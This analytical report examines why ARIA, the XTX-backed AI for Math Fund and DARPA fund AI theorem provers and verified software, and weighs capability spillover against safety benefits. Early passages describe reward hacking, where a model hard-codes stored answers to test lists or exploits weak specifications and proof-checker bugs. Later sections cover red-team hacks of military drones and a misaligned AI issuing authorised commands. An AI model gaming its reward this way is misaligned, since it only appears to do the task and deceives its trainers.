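One of his reasons concerned reward hacking, where a model in training finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a developer who wants a model to write sorting programs might reward it when a program gives the right answer on five test lists. The model can earn that reward with a program that recognises the five lists and prints stored answers. If the reward requires a proof that the program sorts correctly, the program has to work for every possible list.

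A model that has to prove its program correct can still cheat by exploiting a weak specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The model may also find a bug in the proof checker. ARIA later warned that AI-driven proof search "will relentlessly find" such flaws, and the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed in September 2026 that they exist. Dalrymple said only that checked proofs were harder to game, which is true if people write the specifications carefully.

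He also expected ARIA to benefit. Models trained on the toolkit would use it better, so each new model release would make the toolkit more valuable. If that worked, AI companies would supply and pay for much of the proof-finding ability for which ARIA had set aside £18 million.

### Are the two positions consistent?

ARIA did not publish anything it had promised to keep secret. The models it had worried about were never built, and the thesis had always called for open tooling. The 22 theory projects ARIA lists cover subjects such as languages for describing uncertain systems and certificates for neural networks. Together they are supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of these languages rather than a trained prover.

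However, ARIA originally worried that a capability would spread, which can happen no matter who trains the model. In 2024 ARIA wanted a board with a public mission to review every release, but a company that gains part of the same capability by training on ARIA's toolkit decides for itself who may use it. Dalrymple did not explain in the interview what had happened to the misuse risk.

One answer is that if equally good provers are coming anyway, as he forecasts, keeping a British one secret denies very little to a wrongdoer. ARIA could therefore still believe that the technology was dangerous and stop paying to hide it. But this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the toolkit could be invaluable for training. ARIA gains little by offering the toolkit to the companies unless it substantially changes what they can do. If it does, ARIA is speeding up something it once wanted to hold back,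 and cannot say that it would have happened just as soon without the toolkit.

Differential progress could resolve the conflict. AI companies will train models to write code whatever ARIA does, and a good supply of verification tasks might lead them to put more effort into code that comes with a proof. That would shift development towards safer software, even if overall progress were no faster. But Dalrymple offered no evidence on how much of the skill models gain from these tasks would carry over to hacking or AI research.

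Cancelling the secret project was easier to justify than encouraging companies to train on the toolkit. The cancellation only required ARIA to believe that the money would achieve little, while encouraging companies also requires some confidence that the spillover will do more good than harm.

### Strengthening defences without waiting for an agreement

By May 2026 Ammann had taken over as programme director and Dalrymple had become a technical adviser. Ammann's new thesis renumbered the technical areas, so TA2 means applications from here on.

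ARIA now thought a timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely, so Ammann turned directly to the defences that such an agreement was meant to give people time to build. She called this goal societal resilience. Verified software can protect a water company that installs it, even if nobody restrains the AI attacking the company. This goal is narrower than the earlier one, because software that resists intruders does not stop an AI from deceiving its own users.

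Ammann chose cybersecurity as the first application and explained why in a letter, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). She argued that models that find bugs help attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to install the repairs, often on old systems that are hard to switch off, and attackers can use the delay. A proof that a program has no bugs of a certain kind would spare its owners finding and repairing them one at a time.

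In its call for proposals, ARIA noted that one Anthropic model had already found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that another had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. People could not write proofs fast enough to keep up. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 operating-system core took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

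ARIA also argued that the attacker's advantage comes from how people currently build software. An attacker who can only send data to a computer has to find an input that makes a program do something its designers did not intend, and a proof can rule out every such input. That guarantee holds only if the specification is right, and ARIA left out attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with a supplier's products. By the estimates ARIA cites, attacks that don't depend on phishing, other tricks on people or compromised suppliers account for only 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

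In its call, ARIA suggested an example project to verify the software that decides which devices may connect to what over WireGuard. Many organisations use this system for encrypted connections to let approved devices reach a private network. The proof would show that only authorised devices can discover and reach the right parts of the network, even as administrators add devices, change keys and withdraw permissions. For example, an outdated setting could not let a laptop back in after it lost access. But the proof would assume that the encryption works and that the organisation gave each identity to the right person, so it would not stop an impostor who obtained a genuine identity.

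### Tools for fleets of AI agents

To verify software on this scale, ARIA wants large numbers of AI agents to work on the same proofs at once. Existing proof assistants were designed for human users, who write text files and wait for the program to check them. ARIA's toolkit would keep programs, specifications and proofs in a shared database. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof. It would also record failed attempts so that other agents don't repeat them. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational database, a 1970 idea that underlies much of today's data storage.

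Several of these features would also help AI companies train provers. ARIA wants the checker to run close to the AI model, perhaps on the same machines, so that the model gets results almost immediately. Training a prover requires the same fast feedback. ARIA also wants to store counterexamples and feed them into the next search. It therefore cannot make the toolkit much better for verification at scale without also making it more useful for building stronger provers.

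### Where the cybersecurity money has gone

The call, published in May 2026, offered £20 million for three to six teams of builders and one independent team of attackers. Its rules on who could apply and what they could release differed greatly from those of a year earlier. Companies and universities could both apply. Builders would own their software but had to publish every specification and proof so that outsiders could inspect and judge their claims. Under the cancelled award, a board would have had to consider the risks before releasing anything. Now a team that took no steps towards using or selling its software within 12 months of finishing could lose the commercial rights or have to make the code public.

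Publishing a specification also shows attackers what the proof leaves out. The testing partly allows for this, because the attackers in the tests can watch the work from the start and so know at least as much as an outsider who has read the published proof. Builders work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for the attackers to try to break it, and one week to study the results and choose a harder target.

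After the first deadline on 1 July, ARIA awarded £22 million to eight projects. They range from protecting code on millions of Android devices to containing AI agents, the work closest to the programme's original purpose. ARIA kept the call open for more builders. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for a later round, gave a cut-off of 31 October 2026, but in early December ARIA was still accepting applications for review in quarterly batches.

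### What the new plan leaves open

Ammann's plan assumes that people can get a lot of help from AI agents without trusting them blindly. A proof checker makes this possible for proofs, but agents will also help write the models and specifications. ARIA accepts that how much agents can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. The programme now depends partly on AI staying fairly trustworthy, though it began as a way to use AI safely even if it wasn't. ARIA lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

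Nobody has yet been named to maintain the toolkit when the programme ends. Under the 2025 plan, the non-profit that won the machine-learning award would have taken over in autumn 2027, but ARIA cancelled the award. Ammann's thesis raises the question of how to organise the maintenance, standards and governance of an open-source project that many groups will share.

The board that was going to weigh the risks of each release is also gone. In the May 2026 thesis, ARIA does not repeat the earlier warning about misuse. It gives the social scientists in TA1.4 the more general question of how institutions can share the benefits of AI-assisted research and reduce the harm. Their answers may influence how ARIA runs the programme, but a company that downloads the toolkit under a permissive licence will not need ARIA's approval to train a model on it.

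## Why do philanthropic funds for AI mathematics pay for provers?

The AI for Math Fund pays for provers that anyone can use, because its backers want mathematicians to make discoveries faster. ARIA, by contrast, first planned to restrict access to its provers. XTX Markets, a trading firm that uses machine learning to forecast prices, provides the fund's money, and the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy runs it.

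### How the fund grew

XTX put up $9.2 million in December 2024. Teams around the world sent in 280 submissions, and according to the University of Cambridge, so many were good that XTX roughly doubled its funding to $18 million. In September 2025 the fund announced its first 29 grants, which were for up to $1 million each and averaged about $620,000.

XTX and Renaissance Philanthropy later added $13.5 million, bringing the total to $31.5 million. Renaissance Philanthropy dated the announcement 5 March 2025, but the year must be a misprint for 2026, because the announcement reviews the 2025 winners and sets a deadline of 30 March 2026. Its page about the fund also dates the new round to March 2026.

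Of the new money, $10.5 million is for a second round of grants, with decisions due in August 2026. The other $3 million is for small grants and for building the field. Seed grants of up to $100,000 can pay for an early prototype, a workshop or a dataset for training AI systems on mathematics.

### An assistant that catches mistakes

In Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko’s XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024), Tom Kalil, Renaissance Philanthropy's chief executive, said the ultimate goal was a digital assistant for mathematicians, like the ones that already helped programmers. He thought it could lead to new discoveries by researchers or by the AI itself.

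In the April 2025 essay *Proof Positive*, Kalil explained that mathematicians need the help because proofs are getting longer and errors can go unnoticed for decades. Researchers at Imperial College London who were translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean found that a missing symbol had invalidated an argument published in 1965. Kalil hoped that AI could find such errors and help correct them.

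Kalil expected the same tools to produce "hack-proof code", safer self-driving cars and better aviation controls, and to find faults in encryption protocols before anyone exploited them. "Hack-proof" is an overstatement, because a proof can only rule out the attacks its specification covers. The other uses are plausible, but they concern the safety of ordinary products. He did not discuss whether the AI itself could become dangerous.

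He also thought AI that could work at the frontier of mathematics was still years away. Within 17 months, Anthropic had a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the result the Imperial researchers were working on.

### Work that nobody has a reason to do

Renaissance Philanthropy says it supports projects that "no one academic or industry lab has the incentive" to take on. Economists call this lack of incentive a public goods problem. Anyone can use a free tool once it exists, so each potential user would rather someone else paid for it.

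On the day the fund opened, Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, posted to the Lean community's forum a list of a dozen missing pieces of basic infrastructure. They included a standard way for Lean to exchange messages with language models and a general tool for premise selection, which means finding the few theorems in a huge library that are likely to help with a particular proof. Jason Rute, who builds AI tools for Lean, worried that the existing tools, including his own, took too little account of their users.

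Another user, Shreyas Srinivas, blamed academic hiring, which gives little credit for making a tool usable. He also asked who would maintain the new tools once a grant ran out, and who would pay the maintainers. The fund's grants last one to two years, so they don't solve that problem by themselves.

The argument is convincing for this kind of infrastructure but weaker for provers, because AI companies sell systems that reason and have an obvious interest in making them reason better. Renaissance Philanthropy also softened its claim a little in 2026, when it described the projects as "unlikely to be undertaken by any single academic or industry lab", which leaves open that some lab might have a reason to try.

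This argument would be awkward for a funder worried about spillover, because a funder who claims that nobody else would have built a tool can't also claim that its risks would have arisen anyway.

### One funder's benefit is another's cost

In the launch announcement, published in Markets Media's *XTX Markets is Founding Donor of AI for Math Fund* (2024), Kalil said that AI for mathematics could advance fundamental mathematics, "the reasoning capability of AI systems", and the automatic writing of code that a machine can verify.

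Safety grantmakers would count the third as a benefit and the second, capability spillover, as a drawback. Most have no strong reason to support or oppose the first.

Kalil wants all three, so he does not need to separate them. A safety grantmaker would want verified code without the general improvement in reasoning, but an AI that writes a program together with its proof needs to be good at both programming and mathematics. How far a project can produce verified code without improving general reasoning depends on what it builds.

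### What the first grants pay for

Renaissance Philanthropy describes the first round as a mixture of datasets, better interaction between mathematicians and provers, improvements to core tools, field-building and "high-ambition moonshots". Some projects fit more than one description.

**Datasets.** Kevin Buzzard's team at Imperial College London is translating the statements of hundreds of theorems from recent journals into a formal language. According to the college's 2025 announcement, existing AI could handle only school-level mathematics, and the team wanted to give it research-level material. Provers can practise on formal statements without proofs, since Lean can check their attempts. Having specialists prepare the statements should also reduce the mistranslations that Lean cannot detect.

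A second project connects Lean's mathematical library to the L-Functions and Modular Forms Database, a large collection of computed results in number theory. David Roe and Andrew Sutherland, two of the database's managing editors, will define precisely what its numbers mean and make its results available in Lean as claims that nobody has yet formally proved. A mathematician could then search millions of computed examples for a useful one and prove only the facts they need about it. According to MIT News, the link should help both human mathematicians and AI agents.

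An automatic prover combines known facts into new ones until it has a proof. The number of possible combinations soon becomes enormous, so a good prover has to choose well what to try next. Renaissance Philanthropy's *DEEPER* is using machine learning to guide that choice. Raghu Meka of UCLA and Pravesh Kothari of Princeton are working on a theory of proof search and algorithms based on it. They will test the algorithms on logical formulas whose variables are either true or false, and then apply machine learning to Sidorenko's conjecture, a problem about networks.

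Two other teams work on translation. EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025) describes open-source tools for turning whole research papers into Lean, whereas most earlier systems handled one statement at a time. The project in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Constraining LLMs for Theorem Proving* would add parts to a language model so that it always writes well-formed Lean code. This would prevent one common failure, but well-formed code can still define "odd" incorrectly.

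**Interfaces.** Renaissance Philanthropy's *Copilots for Isabelle* describes AI assistants that computer scientists from Sheffield, Copenhagen and King's College London are building for the proof assistant Isabelle. They will learn from the structured information that users create as they write proofs. In Renaissance Philanthropy's *Leaning and Rocq'ing*, a French team uses language models to translate proofs between Lean and Rocq, so that users of each can use work done in the other. Another team, including Anton Leykin of Georgia Tech, is linking Lean to Macaulay2, a program for algebraic calculations.

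Some research grants also build the field by training people. Members of the EPFL team helped teach a 2026 course in which students used AI to formalize mathematical results. The fund's summer fellowships place more students in its research teams.

In a high-risk project, Jamie Vicary and Pietro Liò at Cambridge are trying to design new kinds of neural network using category theory and sheaf theory, two abstract branches of mathematics that describe how structures fit together. They hope these networks will preserve the symmetries of mathematical objects and so be better at constructing proofs.

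Spillover is more likely from some of these projects than from others. A link between Lean and an algebra program does little for an AI's ability to plan, and guidance for an automatic prover may be of little use outside that prover. Datasets are more likely to spill over, because a company can train a general-purpose model on them without adopting anything else the academics built. The Cambridge project could have the widest effects, since a better neural network might be useful for much more than proofs, but it is also one of the least certain to work.

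### Safer robots

One of the smaller grants has the clearest safety rationale. Pedro Ribeiro and Frank Soboczenski at York received £114,000, less than 1% of the first round, to prove facts about programs that keep responding to their surroundings, such as those that control robots.

They work on refinement, a way to check a detailed design against a looser description. Suppose a delivery robot's description allows it to stop or turn aside when something blocks its path. A design that always stops is a refinement because it does only what the description allows, while one that sometimes speeds up is not. Engineers can get from the description to a finished program in many small steps, and if every step is a refinement, the program will satisfy the original description.

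Each step depends on general laws about which changes are allowed, and a law that looks obvious may be false. For example, the order of two instructions can matter, because a robot that moves forward and then turns left ends up in a different place from one that turns left first. An engineer who assumed that order never matters could build a robot that goes somewhere the description does not permit.

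According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Large Language Models*, the York team will create a dataset of proposed laws, with proofs of the true ones and counterexamples to the false ones. They will train a language model further on it and combine the model with existing software for checking refinements. In the University of York's *Researchers receive £114k For new AI project* (2025), Ribeiro says that disproving a law is just as important as proving one, because it can reveal a mistake before the public uses the system. He hopes the work will help engineers build "safe, ethical and secure robotic systems".

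This is a practical form of Kalil's third benefit. Renaissance Philanthropy also recommends the dataset as a benchmark for training future AI models in mathematical reasoning, so the project could contribute to the second benefit too.

Renaissance Philanthropy's *Vellum* describes a project whose researchers know a lot about verified software, though the grant's stated purpose is to make mathematical exploration and proving easier. A language model will plan a proof and call on several proof assistants and automatic solvers to carry it out. One team member, Jingxuan He, works on making AI-written programs safer, and another, Swarat Chaudhuri, wants to build AI systems that are secure by construction. Chaudhuri works for both Google DeepMind and the University of Texas, so the line between academic and company research is less sharp than the fund's argument about incentives suggests.

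Of five projects the fund describes in detail (York's, Vellum, DEEPER, Copilots for Isabelle, and Leaning and Rocq'ing), only York's has a clear safety reason, which comes from the university's announcement rather than the fund's description. The Isabelle team comes next closest. In the University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving*, one of the team's researchers says that language models are not transparent or reliable enough for formal verification, and proposes combining their flexibility with strict logic. This concern is about whether proofs are sound, and none of the five teams is trying to stop an AI from pursuing goals of its own.

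### What else XTX pays for

Alex Gerko, who founded XTX, gave another $10 million of his own in July 2025 to support Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib. Half went to the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, to help it connect formal mathematics with ordinary language. The other half went to Mathlib, partly to add definitions useful in programming. In Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, the organisations said the work would also provide datasets and infrastructure for future AI tools.

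Mathlib's half of the money started the Mathlib Initiative at Renaissance Philanthropy. The volunteers who checked new contributions to the library could not keep up as it grew, so the initiative hires professional reviewers and builds software to speed up their work. This partly answers Srinivas's question about maintenance, at least for Mathlib, which many of the other tools depend on.

Gerko's donation helps maintain Lean for academics and for companies with much larger ambitions. Lean FRO's timeline includes the release of Harmonic's prover Aristotle and the launch of Axiom, a company that wants to build a "quantitative super-intelligence".

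XTX Markets' AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize is even harder to explain as support for verification. The firm set it up in 2023 with $10 million, half of it for the first publicly shared AI model to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Smaller prizes reward progress, and XTX has launched the third of these, worth $2.2 million. AI systems competing for them submit numerical answers rather than proofs that a machine can check, so XTX is paying directly for mathematical reasoning, with or without a proof assistant.

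The prize also has strict rules on openness, so a company that keeps its best model secret cannot win, however well the model performs. The rules stop a single company from keeping the winning methods to itself, which helps academics and smaller competitors. They also require the kind of irreversible release that ARIA planned its closed facility to prevent.

XTX's wider giving suggests that it came to AI through an interest in mathematics. It has committed more than £350 million to charities since 2020, including over £90 million in Britain, mainly to help more students reach degrees, doctorates and careers in mathematics. The AI for Math Fund's $31.5 million is roughly 7% of that £350 million. XTX employs people trained in pure mathematics and owns more than 25,000 AI chips, so it may benefit from better-trained mathematicians and better AI. But rival trading firms can also use the fund's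 open tools, so commercial advantage is a poor explanation for the fund's design.

### What the backers have said about AI risk

Gerko's statement at the launch was about giving mathematicians the tools to advance their field. He did not mention risks from AI, and neither did Simon Coyle, XTX's head of philanthropy, when the firm announced the extra $13.5 million. Kalil has discussed flawed proofs and insecure software, but in his essay and his statements about the grants he did not raise the possibility that improved reasoning could itself be dangerous.

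In *AI for Math Fund announcement*, Constantin (2024) invited applications on the fund's behalf and encouraged people working on formal verification to apply. She named seven advisers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, and said the money would support research, field-building and open-source tools. She did not warn about misuse or set any conditions concerning AI safety, although the fund's launch soon caused a dispute on a forum where many readers worry about AI.

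These people may still have views on AI risk. They may have considered spillover and decided that a few million dollars would make no difference compared with what AI companies spend. But they did not make that argument when they announced the fund or its grants, so outsiders cannot check it.

Renaissance Philanthropy has been more explicit about a danger in biology. In November 2025 it published "Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms". Such organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules found in nature, and some scientists fear that immune systems could not fight them. The organisation's announcements about the AI for Math Fund contain no comparable explanation of why it considers better provers safe to build and share.

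## Why does DARPA pay for AI mathematics?

DARPA pays for AI mathematics because it expects faster mathematics to give the United States better technology. Its expMath programme, which opened with a call for proposals in April 2025, aims to build an AI co-author for mathematicians. The programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, also runs a programme that looks for mathematical guarantees about AI. In the 2010s another DARPA programme paid for the helicopter test that supporters of formal verification still cite. Unlike expMath, both of those programmes were meant to make machines more trustworthy.

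### What makes mathematics slow

In the call, DARPA blames two kinds of manual work. Mathematicians first split a hard problem into lemmas, smaller results that together prove the theorem, relying on experience to guess which will help. Then they have to prove each lemma, and a proof that looks finished may have a gap. Andrew Wiles needed more than a year to repair his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

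DARPA hypothesizes that automating abstraction, its term for the search for reusable statements such as lemmas, would speed up mathematics by orders of magnitude. The usual proof that √2 is not a fraction uses the lemma that a number whose square is even must itself be even. Suppose √2 were a fraction a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even. By the lemma, a is even, so a = 2c for some integer c. Then b² = 2c², so b is even too. But then a/b was not in lowest terms, so no such fraction exists. The lemma is equivalent to the theorem that odd numbers have odd squares, and it is useful in many other proofs.

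The AI therefore has to propose lemmas, translate them into a language such as Lean, and translate the finished proof back into ordinary prose. A mathematician could then discuss ideas with it in English while a proof assistant checked the details.

In 2025, DARPA thought AI developers were neglecting the kind of AI mathematics it wanted to fund. Most of them were working on school-level problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and DARPA complained that they favored "purely statistical approaches" to the problem of abstraction.

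### How DARPA tests a co-author

Separate teams write the exams, and no organisation can both build a system and test one. The programme lasts 36 months, with an evaluation every six months. DARPA does not plan to drop the weaker teams before it ends.

DARPA suggests that the testers take a textbook or research paper, delete a lemma and ask the AI to fill the gap. In the √2 example, the AI would see the theorem and the rest of the proof. It would have to state the lemma about even squares or an equivalent, formalize it, prove it and explain the proof in words. The real problems will range from introductory graduate textbooks to research papers and cover at least partial differential equations, number theory and computational complexity.

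The target is for the AI to predict and prove the missing lemmas in 90% of the problems, 100 times faster than a graduate student who repeats the solution by hand.

These targets are clear, but a good score could mislead, because an AI may already have read the book. DARPA requires the testers to include lemmas that are not in the training data, which will be hard with the textbooks it suggests, one of which dates from 1979. New papers would be safer. The gap also gives the AI a hint, because somebody already knows that a lemma fits there. A mathematician working on an open problem has no such assurance, so a system could reach 90% and still fall well short of speeding up research by orders of magnitude.

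DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told applicants that the tests would focus on fully automated systems. DARPA wanted human volunteers only to confirm that the AI was faster, and said it was not studying how mathematicians and AI work together. It describes the product as a collaborator but will mostly measure how well the AI works alone. That difference would matter to a safety-minded funder, because an AI that plans and completes a proof unaided is closer to the general reasoning ability such funders worry about than a tool that checks a person's steps.

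### Three reasons, one of them untested

DARPA pays for AI mathematics mainly to speed up mathematical research. In a footnote to its funding call, it says mathematics arguably won the Second World War, through the atomic bomb, jet propulsion and the breaking of the Enigma code. In *Math + AI = Tomorrow’s breakthroughs* (2025), the agency hopes for advances in cryptography, materials science and the study of fluids, and for changes in how people learn mathematics.

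Another reason is national leadership. When DARPA gave early notice of the programme, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers consider expMath to use artificial intelligence (AI) for fundamentally reshaping mathematics* (2025) described its purpose as faster military technology. Shafto argued that the United States has to use its lead in AI to change how people do mathematics, or risk losing its technological lead.

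Yet DARPA wants nearly everything to be public. It expects unclassified work with no limits on publication, encourages permissive open-source licences, and judges proposals partly on whether their terms let other researchers build on the results. Foreign organisations can apply, subject to export controls and security rules. Rival countries will be able to use whatever the teams release, so the policy serves American leadership only if Americans use it better or faster. DARPA argues in the call that openness speeds innovation, but it does not explain why the United States would gain the most.

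The third reason is closest to AI safety. DARPA says on the programme's website that it wants "more rigorous foundations for – and possibilities in – AI". In the call, it adds that AI able to prove its consistency with written documents would help people meet legal, ethical and software requirements. But when an applicant asked whether software verification would count in judging proposals or testing techniques, DARPA answered "No." It gave similar answers about compilers and uses in science and business. Any improvement in AI's trustworthiness would be a by-product that DARPA does not measure.

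DARPA does not mention misaligned AI, misuse of provers or capability spillover in the call, the answers to applicants, the website or the launch announcement. Applicants have to list the major technical risks of their projects, meaning reasons the research might fail, but officials did not ask them to consider harms it might cause if it succeeded. Individual officials may have thought about those harms themselves. The phrase "possibilities in AI" suggests that DARPA would welcome spillover.

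### The first year

More than 130 people attended the kickoff in Arlington, Virginia, including winners of the Fields Medal and the Turing Award, the highest honours in mathematics and computing. DARPA gives the date as March 2025 but probably means March 2026, because it had not yet asked for proposals in March 2025. Harmonic, Axiom, Principia Labs, Math Inc. and Logical Intelligence presented their work, and several explained how the funded teams could use it. Presenting there does not mean a company received DARPA money.

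UCLA (2026) announced its $5 million contract on 1 April. Computer scientist Wei Wang leads the team, which includes Terence Tao, who also advises the AI for Math Fund. They plan to combine AI with formal verification and knowledge graphs, which are maps of how facts relate. Tao said the work could produce many new ways to use the existing mathematical literature. At New York University, Claudio Silva and Chinmay Hegde are building a translator between Lean and LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use to write papers. NYU Tandon says their AI assistants will also learn how individual mathematicians write and reason, although this may add little to their scores on DARPA's fully automated tests.

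By autumn 2026, DARPA's complaint about school contests was out of date. Caltech (2026) listed several research results that AI produced that year. In May, AI disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points. In August, it constructed the first explicit non-sofic group, an algebraic object that mathematicians had sought for 27 years. Caltech links both results to files from OpenAI.

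The list advertised the Caltech Mathathon, a 40-hour contest in October 2026 with expMath and Anthropic among its supporters. The organisers planned to give a hundred teams frontier models and more than $1 million in AI credits to work on open problems. Each team would then have to defend its results before leading mathematicians, who would judge how well the team understood those results. DARPA's targets of 90% and 100 times faster do not measure this understanding. DARPA's website does not yet give scores from expMath's own evaluations.

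### Proofs against hackers

The earlier programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), had the more direct aim of building vehicle software that attackers could not break into. The computer scientist Kathleen Fisher started it at DARPA. Her researchers worked first on a small quadcopter whose design anyone could study. Boeing's engineers then applied the methods to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots.

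DARPA began by hiring a red team of professional hackers to attack the original vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the hackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by some of the engineers, says the red team could have crashed the original helicopter or diverted it anywhere.

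The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They wrote much of it in a new language, Ivory, which rules out common memory errors such as writing past the end of a list. They proved that attacks relying on such errors would fail, and that the quadcopter would discard malformed messages and messages without the right credentials. They also proved that any valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually take effect at the motors. The red team, given all the source code and design documents, spent six weeks looking for a way in over the radio link and did not find one.

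Real vehicles also contain unverified software, so the researchers included some in the next, harder test. They installed seL4, the verified operating-system core, on the communications computer and divided the machine into two partitions. One held the critical code and the other held ordinary Linux with a camera program. The proofs about seL4 show that, if engineers configure it correctly, a program in one partition cannot read or change the other partition's data without permission.

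This time Fisher and colleagues gave the red team full administrator control of the Linux partition. The hackers destroyed the camera program mid-flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. They could not get out of the partition on the helicopter either. Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) dates an attempt on the helicopter to the summer of 2015.

In February 2017, malicious software attacked the helicopter in flight with people on board. The software came from a rogue camera and from a USB stick inserted during maintenance. It compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

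### What the helicopter test can show

The same red team broke into the vehicles before the redesign and failed afterwards, which is strong evidence that the redesign worked but weaker evidence that the proofs helped. The original quadcopter had no security, so a simple credential check might have stopped the first attack. The researchers also moved to a safer programming language and separated critical code from the rest. The published accounts don't describe a comparison vehicle with all these changes but without the proofs.

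A test of compilers, which turn source code into programs a machine can run, isolates the effect of proof better. John Regehr's team tested C compilers on random programs and found 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which its makers had proved correct. According to Fisher and colleagues, CompCert's bugs were all either in a part the proof did not cover or in the proof's assumptions about hardware. The team found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert's after six years of processor time spent looking.

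HACMS also left a good deal unproved. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the helicopter's flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system because its hardware required it. They accepted this because the computer running seL4 stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified. The researchers assumed the hardware worked and could not stop an enemy from jamming the radio.

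The assumption that matters most for AI safety is that every command from an authorised user is legitimate. Cofer and colleagues applied this even to a command that would crash the aircraft, because a military operator might have a reason to give it. A misaligned AI that people had put in charge of the helicopter would be an authorised user, so the proofs would protect its commands from interference.

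A later addition, the geofence, comes closer to controlling an AI. This verified program overrides the rest of the software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. It works much like the backup controller in Dalrymple's plan for ARIA, and it could restrain a misbehaving autopilot as well as a hacked one. But harm is harder to specify than a permitted area, which engineers can define with map coordinates.

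Verifying software takes a lot of expert labor, which is a reason to want AI provers. The roughly 10,000 lines of seL4 needed about 480,000 lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 study that put the number of formal methods experts worldwide at fewer than 5,000, and they concluded that engineers should verify only the parts that everything else depends on. If AI wrote the proofs, engineers could verify considerably more, but DARPA chose not to test expMath's systems on software.

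### Guarantees about AI itself

Shafto's other programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), does stem from a worry about AI. DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), said that the armed forces must be able to operate autonomous technology safely, and that no method could yet guarantee what an AI system would or would not do. It compared current evaluations to quizzes and warned that a model may give a different answer if someone rewords the question.

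The programme funds mathematicians to work out what a model's test results imply about untested cases. DARPA suggests Lipschitz continuity as one tool, which limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes slightly. If a model had a tight limit of this kind, its answer to one question would constrain its answers to all very similar questions.

At the simplest level, the researchers have to predict a model's score on unseen problems to within 5%. If the model gets 80% of them right, the prediction should have been between 76% and 84%. They then move on to whole classes of problems, such as logical reasoning, and finally choose which model design will suit a given class, perhaps before anyone trains the model. Other teams check the theories on open models such as Llama. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million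 contract for the company to build software for these checks.

These documents support calling AIQ an AI safety programme in the broad sense, but its guarantees are much weaker than the ones ARIA wanted. Accurately forecasting that a model will fail one time in five does not make the model safe. A 5% margin is also far too coarse for rare disasters, since Dalrymple's example allowed a risk of only one in 10,000. Such forecasts would mostly help people decide where not to use AI.

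Progress seems to be at an early stage. After a year, Shafto wrote in *Combining theory and benchmarks* that evaluators had "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment", and suggested promising directions for research. A good AI co-author might speed up this kind of mathematics, which could be part of what DARPA means by more rigorous foundations for AI. But expMath's teams will be scored on pure mathematics.

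### From DARPA to ARIA

Fisher left DARPA in 2014 and later returned, becoming director of its Information Innovation Office in May 2022 (DARPA, *Dr Kathleen Fisher*). The office published the AIQ call while she was director. It published the expMath call in April 2025, near the end of her three years in the post, so it is unclear how involved she was in that programme. She then led cybersecurity work at RAND, according to Sifted.

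On 19 November 2025 ARIA named her as its next chief executive, due to start in February 2026. Its announcement opened with the helicopter test but dated it to 2014, about three years too early. Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) said the appointment would raise questions about a shift towards defence research.

The timing only partly supports crediting Fisher with ARIA's turn to cybersecurity. ARIA's previous chief executive, Ilan Gur, had approved cancelling the machine-learning award before she took over. Nine days after her appointment was announced, Dalrymple was already proposing a verified firewall, and ARIA published his argument that HACMS had shown such software could be secure. The full cybersecurity plan followed in May 2026, after Fisher had become chief executive.

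Much of that plan comes from HACMS, including the use of attackers who know the full design. The HACMS red team had six weeks for each assessment, whereas ARIA's attackers get one week in every eight. Shorter rounds let the builders fix mistakes sooner, but surviving a short round is weaker evidence that a system would withstand an attacker with more time.

In ARIA's *100 days in* (2026), Fisher called formal methods "in some ways, the epitome of trust" but very hard to work with. She described AI as flexible but sometimes untrustworthy, and she wants Safeguarded AI to combine the strengths of both.

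## Why have some safety grantmakers stayed away?

DARPA and the backers of the AI for Math Fund can treat better AI reasoning as a bonus. Some people who fund or follow AI safety see it as a reason not to fund provers, because it might make AI much more capable before anyone learns to control it. They have argued this on forums, and one small grantmaker avoids neighbouring fields for similar reasons. Coefficient Giving left provers off its 2025 list of priorities but did not give this reason, and the rest of the list suggests that other considerations mattered more.

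### How to tell what a funder has refused

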